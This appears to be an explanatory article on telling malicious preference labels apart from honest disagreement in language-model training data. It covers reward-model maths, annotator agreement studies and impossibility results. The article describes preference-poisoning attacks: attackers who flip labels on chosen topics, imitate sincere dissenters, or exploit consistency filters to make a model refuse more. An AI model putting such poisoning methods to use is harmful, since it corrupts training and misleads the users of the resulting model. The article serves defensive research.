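# Detecting malicious preference labels in noisy human feedback

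## Preference labels, and three reasons a label can look wrong

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a person judged better. Companies that build large language models collect many of these labels and train on them so that the models give the kind of answer people tend to choose. The people who give the labels, called annotators, may be paid workers or ordinary users of a product. Some annotators may instead aim to change what the trained model does, and a label given for that purpose is malicious. Malicious labels are hard to find because honest annotators also disagree with each other, and a dishonest choice between two texts looks just like an honest one.

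### From a choice to a trained model

A language model starts out predicting text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a model that is given a quiz question and, instead of answering, writes another one about the capital of Italy, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training data. Developers first correct this by training the model to imitate good answers, and then they use preference labels.

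*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected its labels. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selected them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 preference labels. One dishonest ranking would have produced up to 36 bad labels, all on the same prompt.

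In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write a preference record as four items: the prompt x, the responses y₁ and y₂, and a value Z that is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. Some datasets have finer judgements. In the HelpSteer3 data behind NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), each pair has a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

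To turn choices into a training signal, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which every response has a hidden score r and the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

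Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When two responses have equal scores, annotators choose each one half the time. When the scores differ by 1, they choose the better response 73% of the time, and when the scores differ by 3, they choose it 95% of the time.

Nobody observes the scores, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, to fit the labels. If y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l the one the annotator rejected, training minimises the average of

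$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Under this loss, the minority labels help determine the size of the score difference. Suppose the reward model currently puts the better response 1 point ahead. A label for the better response pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.27, and a label for the worse response pushes them together with a force of 0.73. If 73% of the labels favor the better response and 27% favor the worse one, the pushes cancel and the difference stays at 1. Removing the labels for the worse response as errors would therefore discard the evidence that the difference is 1 and not 5.

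In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, keeps the loss above but replaces the score r with a quantity that depends on the language model itself:

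$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response's implicit reward is the log of the ratio of its probability under the model in training (π) to its probability under the starting model (π_ref), multiplied by a constant β that controls how far the model drifts from its starting point. Training on a label makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The update is larger when the model's current ranking contradicts the label, so a surprising label gets more weight than an expected one, whether or not it is honest.

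### Where human labels still enter training

By 2026, people often influence preference tuning only indirectly. According to *What Broke & Why*, the judge is sometimes a human but more often a small network that learns to predict human taste. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, a subset of 140,000 human preferences from Arena (a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote), and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same mixture. The training data of current models therefore includes votes from the public as well as curated annotations. Some pairs in these mixtures have no annotator. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA also induced a stronger model to write bad responses and paired them with good ones from a weaker model.

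Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no preference labels. Instead, a program checks the result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the expected one or whether code passes its tests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker who targets preference data has nothing to corrupt at this stage, because no outside preference labels enter it. They make an exception for training spread over computers that the developer does not control. Lightning, the smaller of the two models in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), went through only imitation training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

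The exemption is limited because a program can check a sum but can't settle whether a refusal was warranted or an answer about politics was fair. Preference labels remain useful for questions like these, on which reasonable people differ, but false labels are also easiest to hide there.

### Three causes, one record

In one example prompt, a parent asks whether a child with a mild cold can still have a scheduled vaccination. The first response is a yes with a short explanation. The second is a refusal to discuss medical matters, with advice to see a doctor. An annotator chooses the second.

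A label can look wrong because of label noise, which is an error from haste, fatigue or misunderstanding, with no aim behind it. For example, an annotator at the end of a long shift might click without reading. Liu and colleagues name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes, and they expect unmonitored annotators to save effort by answering at random. In their model, an annotator either attends to a pair and answers from judgement or ignores it and picks either option with equal probability.

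The annotator may instead have read both responses carefully and followed a guideline that refers medical questions to doctors. That would be context-dependent disagreement, meaning honest disagreement whose rate and direction vary with the prompt, the annotator's background, the instructions or the setting. Instructions alone can reverse a label. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training labels but asked annotators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same person could honestly choose opposite responses to the same risky request. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank the same responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, a detailed answer to a request for instructions to make methamphetamine counts as helpful and also as extremely harmful. *Fine-Tuning Language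 Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found significant disagreement even among annotators who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent, especially where the two texts were alike.

Third, the annotator may want the model to stop giving out vaccine information. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this as an example of what a malicious actor might want.

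All of these cases leave the same record, which contains the prompt, the two responses, and Z = 0. The cause is part of what researchers call hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but does not appear in the data. Recording more information with each label helps only a little. Ji and colleagues asked annotators to rate their confidence from 0 to 3, which may expose some honest guessing, but an attacker can report any rating. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify malicious labels, since any of them could sincerely express an unusual preference.

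### What the attacker can do

Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who can reverse up to B labels but cannot change the prompts or responses, which whoever runs the collection has usually fixed beforehand. The attacker picks the reversals that do most to raise a target response's score above those of other responses, or to lower it below them. Everything else about the model should stay normal. Wu and colleagues measure this by test accuracy, the share of held-out labels that the reward model predicts correctly, and count an attack as stealthy if accuracy does not fall much. They set this bar low on purpose, arguing that people disagree so much anyway that a loss of over 10% in accuracy need not make anyone doubt the data.

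Attackers vary in how much they know. The most informed attacker sees the whole dataset and knows the reward model's design. A weaker one sees and can alter only part of the data, which is closer to the position of a real annotator. Sanderson and colleagues study a more powerful attacker, who also adds a trigger phrase to prompts so that the model misbehaves only when the phrase appears. A detector could look for traces of this attack in the text, but an attacker who only reverses labels leaves none there.

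An attacker can do more with a few labels if the target is narrow. Suppose again that the true difference between two responses is 1. If an attacker controlled 1% of the labels on every such comparison and always chose the worse response, the reward model would fit a difference of about 0.96, which nobody would notice and which wouldn't help the attacker. To make the two responses score equally on a single comparison, the attacker needs about 32% of its labels. That can be a small number of labels because, as Wu and colleagues note, datasets commonly have very few annotators for each query. If there is only one, reversing a single label reverses the recorded preference.

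An attacker can gain control of labels by signing up as an annotator on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, or by getting hired through an outsourcing firm. He can also open fake user accounts, spread malware that submits choices from other people's devices, or bribe existing annotators. Each route is limited by accounts or money, which is the reason to assume a limit on B. Wu and colleagues describe these routes as plausible, not as known incidents, and call practical exploitation an open research question.

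Still, datasets with few annotators are a concern. Wu and colleagues calculate that four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of an open safety dataset with about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators. That figure is 4/70, or 5.7%, and assumes that everyone does an equal share of the work. On the same assumption, a single annotator would account for 1.4% of the dataset, more than the 0.3% that was enough in Wu and colleagues' most successful attack on a language-model reward model.

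The 6% is best read as the share of labels an attacker could falsify, not the share that would survive to training. The figures match BeaverTails, for which Ji and colleagues report over 70 crowdworkers, a quality-control department that re-evaluated their annotations, and an average of 3.34 annotations from different workers for each question-answer pair. These checks would probably have caught a crude attacker. It is much less clear that they would have caught one who labeled most pairs honestly and gave false labels only on a chosen topic, since a reviewer might well have attributed those labels to taste.

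### How much one odd label reveals

Suppose that a pair of responses has a score difference of 1, so that honest annotators choose the worse response 27% of the time. This is not an artificially hard case. Two honest annotators would agree on such a pair 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), and Ji and colleagues report agreement of 61% on harmlessness and 62% on helpfulness, though a real dataset mixes easy pairs with hard ones. Suppose further that 1% of annotators are malicious and always choose the worse response. A label for the worse response arrives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is malicious is

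$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.27} \approx 0.036$$

or about 3.6%. The odd label has raised the suspicion from 1% to 3.6%, and it remains overwhelmingly likely that an honest person gave it. In 10,000 such labels, about 2,760 would favour the worse response, and only 100 of those would be malicious. A developer who threw all of them out would lose some 27 honest labels for every malicious one. The rest would then be unanimous, and the reward model would learn that the better response is better by an enormous margin, which is false.

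Careless annotators make malicious labels harder to detect. If 10% of the labels are careless coin flips, 1% are malicious and 89% are honest judgements, then about 80% of the labels for the worse response are honest judgements, 17% are careless and 3% are malicious.

The answer depends heavily on how close the two responses are. With 1% of annotators malicious and no careless ones, Bayes' rule gives:

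| Score difference | Honest annotators who choose the worse response | Probability that a label for the worse response is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 60% |

The share of malicious annotators matters too. If four in 70 are malicious, the probability at a difference of 1 rises from 3.6% to 18%, which would justify a second look but hardly an accusation. At a difference of 5, a single odd label is real evidence even when malicious annotators are rare. But the developer does not know the true difference, and the reward model estimates it from labels that include the malicious ones.

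## What honest disagreement looks like in annotation data

An odd label is more suspicious the less often honest annotators would give it. The calculations above took that rate from the Bradley-Terry model. In measurements of real annotators, the rate is high and varies with the question, the person and the task design.

### How often annotators agree

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response. This makes data look better than they are, because two people flipping coins agree half the time. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

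$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.428 if chance agreement is 50%. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. On the other 42.2%, two experts outvoted the third, so a detector that flagged every outvoted label would flag 14% of all the labels.

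*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house experts with people hired from the public. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets built mostly on requests from real users. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) includes a test of which of two arguments people find more persuasive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites figures from two early projects, including *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

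| What people judged | How the figure was computed | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics | Experts against public annotators on 209 pairs, ties allowed | 70% same verdict, 4.5% opposite winners | *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, 2024 |
| MultiPref, 10,000 pairs | Four annotators per pair; kappa that penalizes large gaps more | 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
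| HelpSteer2, 12,000 pairs | Three to five annotators per pair; same kappa, on differences between helpfulness scores | 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
| Persuasiveness of arguments | Raw agreement between annotators | 56.0% | *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers against hired labelers | 77% ± 2% | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023 |
| Best of four texts, 2019 | Researchers with each other; researchers with labelers | About 60%; 38% or 46%, depending on the task | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023 |

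*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) quotes similar figures from earlier work, 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions.

The 2019 figures look poor partly because there were four options, which puts chance agreement at 25%. Agreement of 60% therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.47, slightly higher than the kappa for the experts who judged research reports. The agreement between researchers and labelers corresponds to a kappa of only 0.17 or 0.28. Kappa also varied by topic among the research reports, from 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology to 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts.

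Many disagreements are about whether either response is better. In the 209-pair test, the two groups gave different verdicts on 30% of the pairs but chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. In the other disagreements, one group called a tie. If the annotation form has no tie option, annotators have to choose arbitrarily in such cases. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reports a close reading of part of Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators facing two bad responses had to pick one at random because the form had no way to mark both as bad. Other odd labels came from annotators who agreed about what a response contained but not about how serious it was.

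Preferences can also depend on whether people are asked to rate responses or rank them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that when people rated two responses separately and also ranked them against each other, the ratings and the ranking conflicted on 60% of comparisons. People also contradict themselves over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68.0% of them.

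Papers on training often express this disagreement as a noise rate. Liu and colleagues, citing four papers from 2023, write that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets. If every pair had one right answer and each annotator independently missed it 20% of the time, two annotators would agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), which is close to several rates in the table. But annotators could also agree at that rate without making any mistakes, if they preferred different things. Agreement figures alone can't distinguish these explanations, so computing a noise rate from them assumes that each pair has a right answer.

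### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes in individual cases. They obtained each annotator's labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose earlier public versions had merged the labels into one verdict per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

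The researchers then read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. To test the categories, three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, even though they had designed the categories themselves.

| Class | Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
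|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
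| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. In one underspecified task, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes the virtues of the database in the first person, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are sensible readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences account for most of the disagreement and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of it. The errors category is closest to label noise, since an annotator may overlook a false statement, but annotators can also notice the same mistake and disagree about how much it matters.

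The two columns differ most on refusals. Annotators disagree over safety in 16% of the MultiPref cases and over the wording of a refusal in 20%, but neither disagreement appears in the HelpSteer2 cases. A developer therefore can't measure the normal level of disagreement in one dataset and treat anything above it in another as suspicious.

The taxonomy also has no category for bad faith. If an attacker rejected detailed answers about vaccines to make the model less informative, a reader would probably classify the disagreement as one about length or safety. The study therefore shows that most disagreements have a plausible innocent explanation, but not that this explanation is true in every case.

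### Disagreement depends on the person and the subject

Zhang and colleagues cite Forbes and colleagues (2020) and Santy and colleagues (2023), who found that judgements of morality and toxicity vary with people's backgrounds. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) examined this variation for requests to AI systems in *PluriHarms*. They had 100 people recruited through Prolific each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline prompts, on which they expected people to differ. The participants also answered questions about their background, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

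People who had experienced more toxicity online, or who used social media more, gave higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These differences were systematic but small. Personal traits on their own explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, and combinations of traits raised that to 6.9%. In a separate model, features of the prompts explained 27.3%. An annotator's traits are therefore a weak predictor of how that person will rate a typical prompt.

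Participants' backgrounds and values predict slightly more about their ratings when the subject of the prompt is known. The weight that participants gave to harm to children varied with their race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics. Participants who favoured authority and power over universalism and benevolence reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to child harm and unfairness. All of these interactions were statistically significant but small. The participants rated prompts on a scale rather than choosing between responses, so the effect sizes may not carry over to preference labels, although the many MultiPref disagreements about refusals suggest that the pattern does.

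An annotator can therefore be typical on most prompts and unusual on a few. Suppose someone sides with the minority on 27% of comparisons in general but on 60% of those about sexual content, and that such comparisons make up 50 of a batch of 1,000. Their overall minority rate is 28.7%, which is within ordinary sampling error of 27%. A developer who looked only at the 50 comparisons would see 30 minority votes, far more than the expected 13 or 14. But the same votes could come from a person with strong views about sex or from an attacker who labels honestly everywhere else.

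### Labels without a settled opinion behind them

So far we have assumed that an honest annotator has a preference to report. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this, drawing on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when many people answered the same policy question months apart, their two answers were almost uncorrelated, because they had no opinion and gave an answer anyway.

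Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four categories that need different handling. Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no view but respond because the task requires it. Annotators form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever stands out, and these may differ the next day. Measurement artifacts come from a failure of the task, such as when someone misreads the scale. Genuine preferences reflect the annotator's own values or tastes, even if these are not yet fully settled.

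One proposal is to use consistency checks to identify non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the responses, or compare an annotator's answers to different items about the same value. Inconsistent answers to repeated items suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change when an item is reworded suggest a constructed preference. These checks don't detect when annotators consistently interpret a criterion in different ways. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both pass every check and still disagree.

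Researchers applied the repeated-item test to PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as an unsettled genuine preference. One annotator scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

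These proportions describe only the 44 cases, which the researchers selected for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on their judgment of what people could plausibly have opinions about. They treated greetings as offering no basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The rate of inconsistency depends on which items are compared. In their main analysis, 19.9% of similar PRISM pairs had a gap of at least 15 points, but in a wider pool with the same similarity threshold the share was 54.9%.

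The rewording test used seven pairs of similar prompts from PluriHarms. Three pairs contained requests judged equivalent, but in 16.7% of those comparisons the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but in 7.9% of the comparisons the ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points.

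Some people would dispute that the paired requests are equivalent. The two reactor prompts received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators as a group distinguished between prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which prompt was worse in the remaining pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent checking would make the results more convincing.

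### What a filter for inconsistency removes

If some labels have no opinion behind them, it seems natural to discard the annotators who produce them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested what this would do to the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, keeping only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts, they then computed

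$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected for random sets of the annotator's ratings}}$$

A value well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly, and a value near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the ratings.

The consistent annotators were stricter. Those below the median for inconsistency rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than those above it, and the correlation between inconsistency and mean rating was −0.65. If the two groups are the same size, dropping the inconsistent one would raise the overall mean by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

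Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated a small annotation project. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated its harmfulness above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results show 17 reversals when only consistent annotators took part and 11 when only inconsistent ones did. If the comparison covered all 150 prompts, the filter reversed 11.3% of the judgements, and the reported 18.6% is close to the two counts combined (28 of 150, or 18.7%). Keeping a random half of the annotators would also have reversed some close calls, so even 11.3% may overstate the effect of inconsistency.

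The measure has another weakness. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were, so prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. Someone who distinguishes a request for safety information from a request for methods gets a higher inconsistency score than someone who considers every prompt about self-harm dangerous. The filter may therefore remove some people who are judging case by case.

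Whatever the right interpretation, the annotators who were unusual by this statistical measure also held different views, and removing them made the data stricter. Any filter that removes unusual annotators could have the same effect, so a developer should compare the majority verdicts on each topic before and after filtering. Such a filter might also help an attacker who wants the model to refuse more. The attacker could give uniformly strict ratings, pass as consistent, and gain influence as the filter removed permissive annotators.

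Annotators' inconsistency scores also form a continuous spread, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, and background, politics and psychological traits barely predict them. In the statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the remaining variance and differences between people for about a tenth. The same annotator can be consistent on one theme and erratic on another. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

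### Clean the disagreement or keep it

Researchers and developers who remove disagreement from their data have reasonable motives. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard training on majority verdicts treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote, which makes the model confident where the evidence is weak. They add that annotators differ in expertise and attention and that some may give adversarial labels, so treating all annotators alike lets the worst ones do damage.

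Huang and colleagues' method assumes that each comparison has an unobserved true preference. It starts from an estimate of each annotator's reliability and infers the most likely true preference for every pair. It then re-estimates each annotator's reliability from how often their labels match those preferences, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. Pairs on which reliable annotators disagree count for less in training, though even an evenly split pair keeps a weight of 0.5 out of 1. Huang and colleagues say that the true preference is a statistical device, not meant to impose a single correct answer. They report better results than standard methods.

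In practice, though, the method does impose an answer, because it trains only on the inferred preference. Minority labels only weaken the push toward the majority's choice, instead of limiting the gap between the two responses' scores as they do in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Honest annotators who often side with the minority also get low reliability scores, which reduce their influence on unrelated topics. An attacker who labels most pairs honestly gets a high reliability score, which gives the few false labels extra weight.

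The case for keeping disagreement is that it is part of what people were asked to report. Li and colleagues treat it as evidence of how different people understand harm, and found that adapting safety models to individual annotators improved predictions of those annotators' ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on all the individual labels to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. On MultiPref, their main version chose the preferred response about as often as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). But when given one pair on which annotators strongly disagreed and one on which they agreed, it ranked the first as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model, which is slightly worse than guessing. This modest success suggests that developers can partly predict from the texts where honest people will differ,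 and could expect more odd labels there.

Keeping every label also has a drawback, because it preserves careless and malicious ones. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a developer may then mistake confusion about a task for a real difference in values. Removing labels is easiest to defend where a response is demonstrably wrong or an annotator contradicts himself on an identical item, and hardest on matters of style, safety and politics. The annotation studies suggest that these matters account for most disagreement, so a general rule of removing dissent would mostly remove honest opinions.

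A developer can also train on a cleaned version of the data and still store the original labels with the annotators' identities. Many public datasets don't allow this. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement and gave only one merged verdict for each of the others, so nobody could have used it to check whether the same annotator kept dissenting on a particular subject.

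## What labels alone can and cannot reveal

A developer who records each annotator's choices can see which annotators vote alike and on which subjects, but may still be unable to tell whether an unusual group is sincere, however many labels they collect.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

One hundred annotators compare pairs of responses. In the pairs about vaccination, response A gives information and response B declines to. Eighty annotators choose A with probability 0.9, and the other twenty choose it with probability 0.1. On every other subject, all hundred choose the more popular response with probability 0.9. Apart from these tendencies, their choices are independent.

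In the first case, the twenty annotators sincerely think a chatbot should leave vaccine questions to doctors. In the second, they are attackers who want the model to withhold vaccine information, and they copy how the sincere minority votes, including its occasional votes for A.

In either world, sorting annotators by their majority choice on just five vaccination pairs would put 99% of them in the right group. The developer could also measure the group's influence. The twenty lower the share of votes for A from 90% to 74%, which shrinks the score difference in a Bradley-Terry model from 2.2 to about 1.05. But the labels provide no evidence about motive, because every possible dataset is equally likely in both worlds.

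Let P₀ be the distribution of the data in the sincere world and P₁ the distribution in the world with attackers. A test T reads the data and returns 1 for "attack" or 0 for "no attack". Since P₀ and P₁ are identical, its false-alarm probability and its miss probability satisfy

$$P_0(T=1) + P_1(T=0) = P_0(T=1) + P_0(T=0) = 1$$

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more, which is no better than a coin toss. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) states this result for anonymous choices between two options. The argument requires only that the two distributions be equal, so it also applies to labels that identify the annotator.

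The same holds for detectors that flag individuals. If a detector flags 19 of the 20 attackers on average, then in the world where those 20 are sincere dissenters, it also flags 19 of them on average, a false-positive rate of at least 19% among all honest annotators. If ten of the twenty were sincere and ten were attackers, no one could tell from the labels which were which. A developer who thought an attack 5% likely beforehand should still think it 5% likely after a million labels. An odd label raised suspicion in the earlier calculations only because attackers gave it more often than honest annotators did.

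Real attackers may imitate sincere dissenters less well, for example by never voting for A. A sincere dissenter who votes for A a tenth of the time would choose B in all of 20 vaccination pairs only 12% of the time, so twenty annotators who all did so would stand out. But the developer would have to know that rate, and a minority with firmer views might never vote for A. Labels expose attackers only if the developer can rule out honest explanations on other grounds, which is easy when an annotator prefers garbled text to a fluent, correct answer but hard when the annotator prefers a refusal.

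Telling the two worlds apart requires information that would differ between them, such as evidence that someone paid the twenty for their votes. More labels of the same kind would not help.

### Anonymous labels hide the groups too

Without annotator identities, a developer can't even tell that there are two groups. Saravanan and colleagues describe the responses to each comparison with three quantities. The average direction of preference, μ, runs from −1 if everyone prefers B to +1 if everyone prefers A. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance across annotators' individual average directions. Finally, α is the share of responses that are really ties, refusals to choose or judgements that the options can't be compared. A forced choice turns these responses into coin flips.

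Anonymous choices determine μ and nothing else. The share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2, and the other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

In the vaccination example, μ is 0.48 and τ is about 0.41. Very different populations would give the same 74% of votes for A:

| Population | Votes for A | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | "No preference" answers, if allowed |
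|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% choose A with probability 0.9; a sincere 20% with probability 0.1 | 74% | 38.5% | 18% | 0% |
| The same, but the 20% are attackers | 74% | 38.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.74 | 74% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Everyone has no preference 52% of the time and otherwise chooses A | 74% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 52% |

Asking the same annotator twice separates the populations with two groups from the others. Saravanan and colleagues prove that two different annotators disagree more often than one annotator's two answers do, by exactly τ/2, which here is 20.5 percentage points. Allowing "no preference" as an answer then separates the last two populations. Together, the two changes identify all three quantities.

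The repeated answers must be fresh judgements, however, because an annotator who picks at random the first time and remembers that answer the second time will seem to have a stable opinion.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated data. They built comparisons that called for removing noise, adapting the model to different users, or asking again. A rule given only anonymous choices picked the right treatment about as often as chance, while a rule given repeats and abstentions recovered all three. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues about DPO, that choices between two options can mix subpopulations together, and that separating them then requires richer feedback.

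Neither kind of extra feedback distinguishes the first two rows of the table, because a committed attacker is as persistent as a committed dissenter and has no more reason to abstain. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that persistent disagreement always reflects legitimate differences in values.

### When attackers outnumber honest raters

In the vaccination example, most annotators were honest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied the case where honest raters may not be a majority. Their raters score items from 0 to 1 instead of choosing between pairs. A fraction α of the raters is reliable (unrelated to the α above). The rest may answer however they like, collude, and know exactly how reliable raters behave. The organiser wants to find the best fraction β of the items, such as the best tenth.

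If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, attackers can make it impossible to identify the reliable raters from the ratings alone. Suppose 30 of 90 raters are reliable, and the attackers split into two groups of 30. Each group copies the way reliable raters behave but shuffles the items, so that it praises and criticizes a different set. All three groups then agree internally to the same degree and make the same kinds of errors, so the organiser has to rate some items personally to find the reliable group.

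Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm uses the fact that there can't be many such groups. If 30% of the raters are reliable, at most three separate groups can be as large as theirs. The difficulty is that each rater sees only a few of the items, so two raters will rarely have rated the same one. The algorithm therefore looks for structure in the whole table of ratings:

1. It fills in a table that marks, for each rater, which β share of the items that rater probably considers best. It picks the table that best matches the observed ratings, subject to a limit on the table's nuclear norm, a measure of how many distinct patterns the rows contain. Reliable raters have nearly identical rows, so this limit filters out their individual errors.
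2. The organiser rates a random sample of items after everyone else has finished, so that attackers cannot adapt to these ratings.
3. The algorithm scores each row by how well its chosen items do in the organiser's ratings, averages the best-scoring α share of the rows, and turns the average into a final set of items.

Fixing the number of chosen items per row prevents spammers from gaining influence by giving out more top scores. Without this limit, if good items are rare, a spammer who gives the top score to a random half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who praises only a tenth of them.

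For equal numbers of raters and items, the algorithm succeeds with 99% probability if each rater gives k ratings and the organiser gives k₀, where up to constant factors

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\epsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \ge \frac{\log\left(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon\right)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}$$

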